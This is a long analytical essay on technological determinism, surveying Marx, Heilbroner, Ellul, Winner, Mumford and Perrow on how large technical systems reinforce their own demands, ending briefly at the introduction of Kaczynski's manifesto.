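# Technological determinism and the self-reinforcing demands of technical systems

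## What technological determinism claims, and how its hard and soft versions differ

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Hard determinists hold that human choice makes no real difference to where technology leads, while soft determinists hold only that machines are a major cause of social change, working together with laws, prices and habits.

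A familiar example is the town rebuilt around the car. Suppose that in 1920 most people in a town walk to work, school and the shops, and a few families buy cars because driving is quicker. More families follow, and the council widens the main street and builds a car park. A grocer moves to a cheaper plot at the edge of town, where customers can park. The bus company loses passengers and cuts its evening service, and the new school opens two miles out, where land is cheaper. By 1970 a household without a car has trouble buying food or holding a job. Someone chose each step, usually for a sensible reason, but neither the council nor any resident ever chose the town of 1970 over the town of 1920. A determinist says the car caused the change, while a critic says councillors, grocers and drivers caused it and could have acted differently.

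Part of this disagreement is about what "car" means. It can refer to the artifact, which is the vehicle itself, or to technique, which covers methods such as mass production, traffic engineering and the planner's formula for parking spaces. (The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" for all methods that people rationally choose for efficiency in any field, including machines.) It can also refer to the sociotechnical system, which includes roads, fuel, insurers, licensing offices, traffic rules and the skill of driving. The claim that "the car changed the town" is false of the artifact, because a vehicle alone doesn't force anyone to do anything, but it is quite plausible of the system. Many arguments start with one of these two meanings and switch to the other.

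Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, objected to this slide in a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis, an American journal. His example is the stock claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He argued that when a machine is the subject of the verb, readers lose sight of the economic and political relations that caused the upheaval. The opposite error is to define "technology" so broadly that it includes every institution and skill a machine depends on. "Technology shapes society" then comes close to meaning that society shapes itself.

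### Autonomy and shaping

The sociologist MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, separated two claims that determinists tend to make together. The first, autonomy, is that technical change follows its own logic and social factors do not cause it. The second, shaping, is that technical change is the most important cause of social change. MacKenzie pointed out that calling technology the "prime mover" of history requires both claims, because a prime mover must itself be unmoved.

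Either claim can be true without the other. If every industrial society had to adopt electric power after steam, technical change would be autonomous, but those societies could still differ in their property laws, parties and families. The medieval mill is an example of shaping without autonomy. The historian Marc Bloch's work, which MacKenzie cites, suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills and preferred central water-mills, where they could exact dues more easily. Technical change did not follow an independent course here, because the lords favored the machine that served their interests. Yet the central mill still constrained peasants, since it made it practicable to require them to bring their grain there.

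Evidence against one claim may therefore not count against the other. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *The social shaping of technology*, collected studies of factories, households and armies to show that the social setting fundamentally affects technology. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological determinism* reports a similar argument from critics, that companies develop drugs because people are ill, not the other way around. Both arguments count against the claim that technology develops autonomously, but a technology that people wanted and designed for their own purposes could still rearrange their lives afterwards.

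### From the hand-mill to Heilbroner

The modern debate starts from a remark in Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Siermiński (2025), in *Young Karl Marx in the Age of Progress*, identifies two premises underlying Marx's thinking in the 1840s. The first, the Development Thesis, is that history is the continuous development of the productive forces. The second, the Primacy Thesis, is that the level of those forces determines social relations. These premises closely resemble the determinist claims of autonomy and shaping, but refer to "productive forces" instead of "technology".

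MacKenzie thought the substitution mattered greatly. Marx counted human labour power, including skills and knowledge, among the productive forces, and he regarded human work as conscious activity. If the productive forces include people who think about what they are doing, the claim that those forces drive history is hardly a claim that machines drive it. In *Capital*, Marx also described the coming of mechanised production as a case of social relations shaping technology. MacKenzie drew on the critic Raymond Williams to note that "to determine" can mean to compel, but can also mean to set bounds, as in the determination of a lease. In the second sense, technology limits what people can do, and they act within those limits, sometimes pushing against them.

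Reference works usually trace the term to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), who was concerned more with the mind than with property. He held that "the machine throws out anthropomorphic habits of thought", meaning that people who work with machinery all day come to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect. This is a strong claim about how technology shapes people, since it extends from the organisation of work to what workers believe.

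Heilbroner (1967), another American economist, tested the hand-mill line in *Do Machines Make History?* by asking why technology evolves in the sequence it does and what a machine imposes on the society that uses it. He argued that technical development follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so no society can reach the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered the steam-mill, or nuclear power before it has used electricity. He limited this claim to societies that want to develop such technology.

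For evidence he pointed to inventors who make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along one frontier of knowledge. He observed that technology makes few leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also suggested that many scientists would be willing to forecast technical capability, in general terms, twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. He saw two constraints behind this pattern. Engineers cannot go far beyond existing knowledge, and they cannot build what the industry of their time cannot make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting piston to cylinder. Other industries must also adjust their products to the new machine, which takes specialisation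 and therefore a large stock of capital.

Heilbroner offered this as a plausible case, not a proof, and he knew that whatever came next can always be made to look necessary in hindsight. The argument also has a logical gap. If invention B requires invention A, then B cannot come first, but it does not follow that B will come at all, or that nothing else could have come after A. Such requirements put inventions into a partial order, which allows many routes. A single avenue requires the much stronger premise that only one next step is ever open. In his footnotes, Heilbroner quotes S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner used the count to show that inventions arrive in clusters and so not at random. But the same figures also suggest that a society intent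 on flying can still choose among many ways to do it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) renew the argument from sequence in *The future of AI is already written*. They add the modern process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered independently in 1886, and the telephone filings that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray lodged on the same day in 1876. They also compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards of 1519. After more than 10,000 years apart, both peoples had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. The three run a company that works on automating jobs, and their essay closes with a call for engineers to join it, so they have a stake in the conclusion,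 but their examples still deserve an answer. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that inventions come soon after their prerequisites, among people with similar training and similar aims. It is much weaker evidence about societies that differ. The Aztec comparison does address such societies, but it concentrates on the similarities and gives less weight to differences such as the fact that only the Spaniards had ships that could cross the Atlantic.

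Heilbroner was more careful about what machines impose. Craftsmen in the age of the hand-mill worked at home or in a small shop, at hours that varied with the season. The steam-mill required semiskilled or unskilled operatives who came to a factory and kept to the machinery's timetable. Supervision also changed, from a master overseeing his man to a manager overseeing a workforce. The steam-mill therefore seems to determine some of how work is organized. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner concluded that Marx would have been nearer the truth had he written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He also repeated Gilfillan's warning about engineers who believe that the typewriter brought women into offices, when Japan had women office workers with little help from typewriters. The workforce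 also influences the design of machines, since designers allow for its education and cost.

He conceded still more on autonomy, since some societies cultivate invention and others do not. The system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England but did not last in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to obstruct it. He called the position that remained after these concessions "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James. He also tied determinism to a particular historical period, in which technical change had been released but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. Under a market system nobody in particular governs the adoption of new machines, and laissez-faire governments did little to cushion the results, so people experienced technical change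 as an impersonal force. If he was right, technology appears autonomous largely because the institutions to guide it are missing, and a society could in principle create them.

### Hard, soft and the positions between

Heilbroner's article reappeared in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that Smith and Leo Marx (1994) edited for historians of technology. According to the class notes *Technological Determinism*, their introduction distinguishes a hard version, which locates the power to bring about change in technology itself, from a soft version, which places technology within a social, economic, political and cultural matrix. A hard determinist would expect any town where cars go on sale to end up eventually as the town of 1970, whatever its council does. A soft determinist would say the car made that outcome likely, given cheap land, a council that built car parks and no rule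 about where grocers could set up. A soft determinist would still deny that the residents could have kept the town of 1920 merely by preferring it.

Writers draw the line between hard and soft determinism in different places. Keel (2016), in a set of teaching notes titled *Technological Determinism*, gives a soft version from the scholar Robert McGinn in which technological change is the most important source of social change, necessary for it though not sufficient. This is much stronger than placing technology in a matrix that ranks no cause above any other. Keel also describes a middle position, in which technology fixes the range of options and a society chooses among them according to its beliefs and values. This is close to the sense of "determine" that MacKenzie borrowed from Williams.

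The political scientist Bruce Bimber thought that much of the confusion came from using one name for three different ideas, according to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blogger's review of the collection. In the law-like sense, which Bimber calls nomological, laws connect technology to its social effects, so a given technology produces a given kind of society whatever people want. In the norm-based sense, people use standards such as efficiency and productivity to settle questions that they would otherwise debate on ethical or political grounds. The third sense is unintended consequences, the effects of a technology that nobody foresaw or controls.

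Bimber then asked which of these accounts is both technological and deterministic. The norm-based account fails because its cause lies in what people value, and they might come to value something else. The unintended-consequences account fails because an effect can be unforeseen without being inevitable, and because laws and wars have unforeseen effects too. Only the law-like account passes. Bimber found that a theory of history which met its requirements would be implausible, and he urged scholars to drop the word "determinism" from the discussion. But few serious writers hold the view that passes his test. Even Heilbroner, whom the review names as its representative, had retreated to the soft version. Dropping the word would also leave the town of 1970 unexplained.

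By contrast, Allan Dafoe, also a political scientist, proposed using "technological determinism" for any claim that puts greater emphasis on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. He observed that the term is used mainly by critics to dismiss claims. His definition makes determinism a matter of degree. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, likewise treat technological and social determinism as a continuum rather than a dichotomy. On this view, someone can be more determinist about railways than about bicycles, and can rate technology's power to shape society above its autonomy, without accepting or rejecting determinism as a whole.

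### Demands that reinforce the system

A stronger thesis proposes a mechanism by which a technology could gain such power over people who were free to leave it alone. People adopt a system for their own reasons. To keep working, the system needs things such as fuel, spare parts, trained staff, favourable laws and users who behave predictably. People supply these, which enlarges the system, and they let the alternatives decay. Anyone who does not fit in now loses money, time or standing, so most people do fit in. The larger system needs more of the same things, and the cycle repeats. In the town, traffic led to car parks, car parks pushed the shops apart, and the longer distances led more people to drive. Parents taught their children to stay off the street, and employers began to ask applicants whether they could drive.

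A "demand" in this thesis is a condition that somebody has to meet if the system is to keep running. People enforce these conditions, including employers, councils and neighbours. The thesis does not require Heilbroner's single avenue. It can accept that people chose freely at the start and hold that a system acquires autonomy as their choices narrow. Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner developed versions of the thesis for technical systems in general, the historian Thomas Hughes described systems that gain momentum as they grow, and Dafoe traced the pressure to economic and military competition. The thesis also matters politically. According to *Critical Constructivism*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, the supposed "imperatives" of modern technology are one of the two main arguments against democratic control of the economy, and constructivist research on how people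 shape technologies has put them in doubt.

One test of technological determinism is whether different societies converge. If technical systems impose their own requirements, countries with different politics and customs should come to resemble each other wherever they run the same system, as Heilbroner thought Russia and America were beginning to do. Lasting differences would count against the thesis, and *human agency at stake* reports a critique of Barnett and his co-authors on the ground that technological outcomes diverge. However, countries also copy one another, and a copied factory is poor evidence that the factory was bound to appear. The answer also depends on how detailed the comparison is. Nearly all rich countries have an electricity supply, but their tariffs, ownership and safety rules may have little in common.

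If the thesis is right, people will also keep using a technology after their original reason for using it is gone. Suppose the town's residents first bought cars to reach a factory on the far side of the valley, and the factory closes. If they must still drive because shops and schools have moved out of walking distance in the meantime, the system now produces the need it serves. Continued use alone is weak evidence for the thesis, since people may keep a technology because it is still the best one available. The evidence is stronger when the original purpose is gone and people keep using the technology even though a better alternative exists.

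Barnett and colleagues hold that people can restrain a technology when good substitutes exist, and that otherwise bans only delay it. Unless the claim about delay sets a time limit, no ban could refute it, because any ban still in force might eventually end. The Cosmos Institute, in a rebuttal of their essay, calls such belief closer to faith than to law and replies that people have steered technology before. A lack of refusals is also hard to interpret, since people who think resistance is futile seldom try it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who remark that the belief in technology as the driver of history has real consequences when influential people hold it, whether or not it is true.

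How much people lose by refusing a technology, and who bears the loss, is a better measure than whether anyone refuses. A household that gave up its car in 1925 lost some convenience. In 1970 it might have lost a job, and a council that closed the town centre to traffic might have lost shops to the next town. According to the thesis, such losses increase as a system grows, and the growth itself causes the increase. If the losses stay level, or fall because alternatives improve, the thesis is wrong about that system.

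## Ellul and Winner on how technical systems come to set their own goals

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) makes the broadest argument that people can lose control of the methods they apply. He uses "technique" to mean not only machines such as a lathe but also a filing system, a way of teaching children to read or a plan for a military campaign. The book attracted little attention in Paris, but the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre, which helped publish an English translation.

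Ellul thought it was obvious that modern technique is rational and artificial, so he spent little time on those features. His argument that people lose control of technique depends on four others: automatic choice, self-augmentation, the linking of techniques, and autonomy.

### Ellul's argument, step by step

Ellul argued that once someone has measured the results of two methods, nobody really chooses between them, any more than anyone chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. The more efficient method prevails, and the person who seems to choose is only "a device for recording effects and results". Technical methods also displace nontechnical ones. A group that faces skilled propaganda can appeal to culture or religion and fail, or reply with its own propaganda and so adopt the technique it was fighting.

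The comparison with arithmetic leaves out a decision, because someone must choose what to count before 4 can beat 3. A factory can be efficient in output per worker, per ton of coal or per year without a strike, and these measures may rank the same two methods differently. Ellul comes close to admitting this when he mentions large plants that industrialists first concentrated and later tried to break up. He says they had looked at the results "from another point of view", but he does not explain why they adopted it. His evidence about capitalism also fits his argument poorly. He reports that firms bought patents on new machines to keep them idle, and sometimes bought working machines and destroyed them, as at England's largest glass factory in 1933. Ellul read this as a sign that technique would eventually crush capitalism, but capitalism has survived, and the owners seem to have simply preferred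 profit to the more efficient method.

Ellul used "self-augmentation" to mean growth that nobody calculates, desires or chooses. Some of this growth comes from combining techniques, and the more techniques there are, the more ways people have to combine them. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible, and operational research, which began as an aid to military decisions, turned out to suit decisions of every kind. Ellul proposed two laws of this growth, that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it tends to be geometric. The reasoning about combinations is loose. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, which is fast growth but not geometric. Most pairs are also useless, and people still have to find, pay for and want the useful ones.

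Technical systems also grow because one technique creates problems that another is developed to solve. Ellul's example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which households install to make housework easier. The waste runs through the drains and pollutes the rivers. Bacteria can destroy it, but they need a great deal of oxygen, so engineers must find a way to oxygenate rivers before towns can drink from them. Each step addresses a real problem, but nobody intended the final result at the start. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) adds the example of acid rain from power plants, which led to smokestack scrubbers and emissions trading. But people can also respond to such problems by restricting the original technique, as New York City did when it banned kitchen disposal units across much of the city until 1997. And scrubbers became the answer to acid rain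 only after people had decided that clean rain was worth paying for.

Ellul illustrated the linking of techniques with the textile trade. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers use more yarn than spinners could supply. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny to fill the gap, and soon there was more yarn than weavers could use, until Edmund Cartwright produced his loom. Owners grouped the looms together to make full use of one engine, and then had to plan the work. Selling the cloth required banks, credit and limited-liability companies, and moving it required organised transport. Workers gathered around the machines, forming big cities that also needed planning. Ellul held that only the state could coordinate all this, with help from propaganda and mass amusement to keep people able to cope with the work. He saw the result as a single whole, so that nobody could remove its harmful parts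 and keep the good ones.

He called each of these links a necessity because the earlier techniques could not have delivered their maximum yield without the later ones. So Hargreaves's jenny was necessary if mill owners wanted to sell as much cloth as they could. People who would have settled for less cloth did not need it, unless competitors forced them to adopt it.

Ellul concluded from these steps that technology is autonomous. In a later book, quoted in *Technique and Control*, he wrote that technology "maps its own route" and is "an end in itself". In his view, people no longer hold it to an outside moral standard, and they will question anything, even God, before they question technical progress. Politicians keep the formal right to decide, but once the experts have reported, usually only one solution looks reasonable, and politicians who choose another do so at their peril. Ellul did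 not think this had always been so. He argued that the Greeks of the fifth century BC could have drawn practical techniques from their science but deliberately chose not to.

Hanks and Hanks raise the objection that American environmental campaigners won a federal protection agency and laws on clean air and water, which is hard to reconcile with a technology beyond anyone's control. They answer on Ellul's behalf that such victories are real but take place inside a larger tendency that no person or group directs. Ellul had similarly said that his laws describe all techniques taken together, and that any single technique may stall. This reservation protects the thesis, but only by preventing any single refusal from counting as evidence against it. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference at which Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested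 that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. Walter Ong, a Jesuit professor of English, agreed with much of Ellul's work but said he "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Piel's complaint is more damaging, because if a smokestack scrubber, the law that requires it and the campaign for that law all count as technique, then technique grows whatever anyone does.

### The means to the means

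Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, took up Ellul's question but gave a much less mysterious answer. He thought Ellul was wrong to equate science with technique and to picture discovery as a smooth accumulation of details. He also restated self-augmentation as a process that depends on conditions that could fail, rather than as a law. Technique expands if people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, if organised groups work on them in every field, and if there are existing devices and methods to combine.

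Winner started from the technological imperative. He defined technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments", and he insisted that there was nothing occult in this. Some of the conditions are instrumental, such as the other machines and trained staff a device needs in order to work. Others are economic, and these can turn things nobody used to need into scarce resources. Donor hearts, for example, became scarce only after surgeons learned to transplant them.

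Someone who chooses a machine to get a result must also supply whatever the machine needs, and then whatever those supplies need. Winner called these further requirements the means to the means, and illustrated them with an example from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery created a demand for steam engines and coal. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Hauling all of it helped to produce the railway and the steamship, which used still more iron and fuel.

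If people stop partway, the machine produces nothing, or the wrong thing. Once they depend on it for heat, food or light, stopping also starts to look irresponsible. Winner observed that in a society that runs on electricity, a person who opposes the next power plant seems malicious, stupid or mad. He compared having a technology to having a child, in that one decision commits a person to a long sequence of others. People seldom know the whole sequence when they begin, so even those who choose carefully may not fully know what they are committing to.

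Winner's argument is much better than Ellul's automatism because Winner explains exactly where the pressure comes from. It is also weaker, because the obligation holds only for people who still want the result and still prefer the same way of getting it. A town that depends on electricity needs generating capacity, but not necessarily a particular plant or as much power as its utility forecasts. Winner overlooks this in his electrical example when he says that people must build as many plants as the need requires, since people often disagree about the size of the need.

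### From large size to control over ends

Small devices with separate owners rarely create this kind of pressure. Winner's theory concerns large systems whose parts depend on one another, such as a telephone network or an aircraft industry. A failure in one part of such a system can stop the rest, so its managers want every supply and outlet guaranteed. Because they cannot guarantee what lies outside their control, they try to bring suppliers, prices and rules under it. They also plan years ahead because so much capital is at stake. Winner argued that without planning, many such enterprises would fail, and in the worst case the whole network of connections would collapse.

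Customers, voters and legislators are also outside the organisation, and they decide what it is for. If they are free to change their minds, they create as much uncertainty as an unreliable supplier. Managers then have reason to plan the system's purpose too. Winner called the result reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have.

He first described the process on a small scale, using tests that educators had adopted to measure learning but that began to define what learning was. American pupils took college entrance tests that computers could score, so the questions were multiple-choice. Teachers told an official of the testing organisation that if the tests did not require writing, schools would not value it. Pupils spent part of their final year practising for the test.

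The step from planning to control over ends is the weakest part of the argument. Managers who fear an uncertain future have other options, including spare capacity, insurance, shorter contracts and smaller plants. Winner shows that controlling customers or regulators would help them, but whether they try, and whether they succeed, depends on the cost and on who opposes them.

### Five patterns of reverse adaptation

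Winner listed five patterns in which the people who run a system weaken an outside control that should keep the system to its purpose.

Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner described three ways a company can escape market discipline, which is supposed to work because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. The company can buy its supplier, so that a transfer between departments replaces bargaining over a price. It can grow large enough to dictate terms to smaller firms. Or it can sign long contracts, preferably with the state, that settle prices and quantities in advance.

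Regulation is the next safeguard, but Winner thought large organisations normally influence the politicians and officials who regulate them. He named railways, oil companies, food and drug producers and public utilities, but his best examples were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, so the pattern does not depend on private profit. Hanks and Hanks apply reverse adaptation to nuclear power. In 1957 the United States Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped plant operators' liability for an accident, because full insurance would have made the plants too expensive to run. Congress changed the rules on who pays for a disaster to suit the technology, instead of leaving companies to build plants only if they could afford the insurance.

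NASA, the American space agency, is Winner's example of an organisation that seeks a mission to fit its capabilities. After its engineers and contractors had put men on the Moon, NASA proposed its own new work: a space shuttle, aircraft that need only short runways, voyages to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. On the ordinary view of tools, the government should instead have retired the organisation or given it some other work that society wanted done. The projects had little in common, but Winner noticed that the argument for them was always that the country should not break up such a team of people, methods and equipment. He hypothesised that if people regard an organisation as important to society, and it needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose whatever its value to them.

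As stated, the hypothesis is too strong. NASA did get its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975, and most of the grander projects were never carried out. Winner also cited the American supersonic airliner, but Congress had stopped funding it in 1971, six years before his book came out. These cases fit the more modest claim that organisations usually look for more work when they have finished theirs, and that outsiders sometimes give them part of what they ask for.

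In Winner's fourth pattern, companies use advertising, design and promotion to get people to want what the companies are already equipped to produce. Ellul and many Marxists had deplored the resulting needs, which the Marxists explained with a theory of false consciousness. Winner thought "false" was the wrong word, because a person who says he must have an automatic garage-door opener really does want one. But if the manufacturer has worked to create that want, the want is poor evidence that the manufacturer is serving a purpose the public already had.

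When support for growth fades, managers can also find a crisis to justify it. Winner described two familiar kinds, the threat and the shortage. A defence department facing budget trouble produces intelligence of a "gap" in the field where it wants new weapons, and this works best when its counterpart on another continent is doing the same. A supplier announces that a vital resource is running out. Winner accepted that the threat or shortage may be real, but he objected that the organisation often has a near-monopoly on the relevant information. Outsiders can therefore see that there is a shortage but are seldom ready to ask what kind it is or what else might relieve it.

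Power companies combined the last two patterns in what Winner called double reverse adaptation. According to Winner, they spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an "energy crisis". The advertising raises consumption, which uses up the spare capacity. The company then points to a shortage, and the public accepts new plants. Once the plants are built, the company needs customers for their output, so it has a reason to advertise again.

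Part of this has an innocent explanation. Power companies must build enough generating capacity for the busiest hours of the year, and much of it stands idle at other times. A company could sensibly promote electric heating for winter nights and still fear a shortage on summer afternoons. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to know which appliances the companies advertised and when people used them. Advertisements for air conditioners in a city where demand peaked in summer, for example, would support Winner.

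Winner did not claim that every large system behaves in these ways. He said that sometimes ends still direct means as they should, and that this may be mixed with reverse adaptation. He hypothesized that reverse adaptation would become more important as large systems spread. He suggested testing this by working out how much of the federal budget, or of each dollar that consumers spend, reflects one process or the other, but added that "it is not my present purpose to perform such tests". The five patterns are therefore hypotheses, illustrated with examples that Winner chose because they fit.

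### Where Winner breaks with Ellul

Ellul expected technique to end in central control. Separate electricity networks lose money and efficiency until engineers connect them, and he thought the same pressure would eventually join all the large systems under a planning state staffed by an elite of technicians. Winner accepted the early steps of this argument but not the last. He pointed out that just before everything is joined up, there are several very large organisations, each able to influence its own regulators and secure its own budget, with both the motive and the power to resist a central planner. They may ask the state for help, but they do not hand over their affairs in return, and on his account they mostly give the state instructions rather than take them.

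This also changed the meaning of technocracy, which no longer requires rule by experts. Any intelligent officeholder who knows what the power grid or the aircraft industry needs to keep going would feel bound to make much the same decisions, including a senator who has no engineering degree and is thinking of jobs at home.

Winner's version fits the rivalry among agencies and industries better than Ellul's, but it also implies that governments have more room to resist technical systems' demands. Where railways compete with lorries, or one energy industry with another, a government can set them against each other, and each has reason to expose shortages the other has exaggerated.

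### Whether "the system" explains anything

Winner writes that a system controls, seeks, propagates and discovers. He meant large groups of people and machines, "with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking", but he attributed the behaviour to the whole. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to explanations of this type. *Explaining Technical Change* (Elster, 1983) examines the main methods of scientific explanation and uses them to judge theories of technology, including Marxist ones. A functional explanation accounts for a practice by its benefits to something else. Biologists may use such explanations because natural selection links a trait's benefit to its survival. In social life, Elster argued, the benefits of a practice don't explain it unless someone shows the feedback through which they keep it going.

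In NASA's case, the objection is that although the shuttle proposal helped to preserve the agency, this alone does not explain why anyone made it. Administrators may have wanted to save their organisation, in which case their intentions explain the proposal and "the system" adds nothing. They may simply have believed in spaceflight, and the benefit to the agency was a by-product. Or agencies that fail to find new work may disappear, leaving only those that are good at finding it. That would be a true feedback, of the kind found in theories of competition, but Winner does not set one out.

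A related suspicion is that "the system" really means managers and owners. Winner anticipated a Marxist version of this objection, in which the patterns he described are effects of ruling-class power. He replied that anyone in control, whatever their class, would have to take roughly the same steps, citing the Soviet Union as evidence. Lenin wanted workers to run industry, but he also wanted electrification and the American system of time-and-motion study. The revolution changed who owned the factories but made little difference to how they ran. This is good evidence that private ownership is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that technology is. Winner acknowledged that civil war, economic crisis and the character of the leaders also shaped Soviet policy, and Lenin had chosen the American methods on purpose.

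Elster held more broadly that individuals and their goals, beliefs and actions can in principle explain all social phenomena. The Marxist economist Mandel objected that this view is hard to reconcile with a theory of history as class struggle and cannot account for the real course of events. One can defend the patterns without settling that dispute by reading them as descriptions of what organisations reward people for doing. People can respond to those rewards without caring about the system's survival for its own sake. An engineer whose project ends may lose her job, and a manager whose department shrinks loses staff and standing. Where a regulator sets a power company's profit as a percentage of the capital it has invested, the company's executives earn more for shareholders by building plants than by persuading customers to use less electricity.

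Winner's remarks about the aerospace industry contain a feedback loop of this sort. He wrote that the nation may not need a new bomber, but the firms need the contract, and Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston need the firms. The contract pays wages in a city, the wage-earners vote, and their representative supports the next contract. Everyone in this loop acts from ordinary motives, but the word "system" is still useful because the rewards stay in place when the people change. A new manager or senator faces the same rewards, so replacing those in charge may change little.

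The defence has two consequences that Winner might not have welcomed. First, if rewards produce the patterns, people can weaken them by changing the rewards, for example by paying a utility for the electricity its customers save. Second, the patterns are not unique to technology. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, took up birth defects after vaccines had brought the disease under control, though it had no reactors or launch pads to keep in use. Large technical systems differ in how much other people depend on them. Closing the charity would have hurt mainly its staff and the new cause, whereas closing a power company would leave homes and hospitals without electricity. The company's managers can therefore ask for far more, and part of what they say will be true.

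## Why large technical systems would need predictable people

The managers Winner describes try to secure fuel, parts, prices and regulations because a problem with any of them can stop the system. People can also stop it by acting unpredictably. On a single-track railway, trains running in opposite directions have to pass at a siding, so if one driver leaves ten minutes early, the trains may collide head-on. A carter could leave early without this risk because other carters didn't depend on his timing.

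The argument from predictability extends this case to all large technical systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Those parts include people, such as drivers, clerks, customers and passers-by, who get tired or bored and have plans of their own. Operators therefore gain by making people more predictable. They can do this through force, such as fines and dismissal, through training or rewards, or through design, as with a level-crossing gate that keeps carts off the line whether or not the carter would have stopped. As the system grows and its connections tighten, unexpected behaviour causes more disruption, and operators have more reason to control it.

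But engineers can also loosen the connections, by leaving more time between trains or keeping a stock of parts between two machines, so that one person's lapse doesn't stop anyone else's work, or they can give the task to a machine. Even where control would benefit the operators, the system may work well without it. Owners also want obedient workers for reasons that have little to do with machinery, such as lower wages, and claiming that the system requires obedience is a convenient way to answer objections. Anyone who claims that control is technically necessary has to show that the system fails without it, or at least works much worse.

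Predictable people can also be bad for a system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. Operators need strict procedures when one failure quickly sets off the next, because they have no time to improvise. But when parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, the procedures may be wrong, and operators need the freedom to depart from them. Perrow thought nuclear plants had both properties and that no organisation could fully satisfy both needs. Trade unions exploit a milder version of the problem when they "work to rule", which means that employees slow the business down by following every instruction exactly.

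### Human techniques and the magnificent bribe

Ellul illustrated the effect of tight connections with two kinds of factory. In the older kind, described in *The Technological System*, each type of machine had its own workshop, with stocks between workshops, so a breakdown or a worker's mistake in one did little harm to the others. Removing the stocks saves money and space, but a mistake in one workshop can then stop the next.

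Ellul did not expect managers to rely mainly on punishment. He gave a long chapter of *The Technological Society* to what he called human techniques, including vocational guidance, propaganda, sport and medicine. According to *Technique and Control*, he saw the control of individual behaviour as the main area in which technique was advancing. In an introduction to Ellul's book, quoted by Mind Matters (2023), the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote that a technological society requires people to be "content with what they are required to like".

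Career counselling can look the same whether it helps people or controls them, which is a problem for this part of Ellul's argument. A boy who finds work that suits him benefits, even if his employer also gets a steadier worker. Ellul's reading would be more convincing if counsellors regularly steered people into jobs that employers needed to fill and that the people later regretted taking.

The American critic Lewis Mumford put more weight on reward. His *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) divides technology into two traditions. In the democratic one, craftsmen and farmers direct their own small-scale production. The authoritarian one began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of labourers, soldiers and officials in which each person was a replaceable part. These human machines were powerful but fragile, because they depended on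 coercion, villages resisted them, and a break in the chain of command could make them collapse.

Mumford thought modern systems had a stronger hold on people because they shared their goods. He called this a "magnificent bribe", in which people may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly get before. In return, they must ask for nothing the system does not provide and accept everything it offers, in the amounts the system requires. Mumford granted that many of the goods were admirable.

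The bribe explains why people might comply when nobody threatens them, but Mumford overstated the condition attached to it when he wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains". An American in 1964 could take antibiotics and do without a television. Mumford himself went on to recommend redesigning cities for walkers and to welcome a move away from hospital routine in childbirth, and he called the essay a warning, not a prediction. He did not explain what would stop people from accepting the medicine and refusing the rest, as his claim requires.

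Mumford also believed that automation had removed the oldest weakness of authoritarian technics, its dependence on human parts that might disobey. If he was right, the argument from predictability applies less and less to workers as factories come to run without them, though those factories still need customers. Mumford ended with the astronaut John Glenn, who took over by hand when the automatic controls of his space capsule malfunctioned. He used the story to plead for human control, but it also supports Perrow, because Glenn's freedom to intervene saved the flight.

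### Kaczynski's restatement

The most notorious version of the argument comes from Ted Kaczynski, an American former mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 others in a bombing campaign between 1978 and 1995. He signed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), as "FC" and threatened to kill again unless a newspaper printed it. In it, he said he had killed people to get his message noticed. The argument does not justify the murders, but whether it is sound is a separate question.

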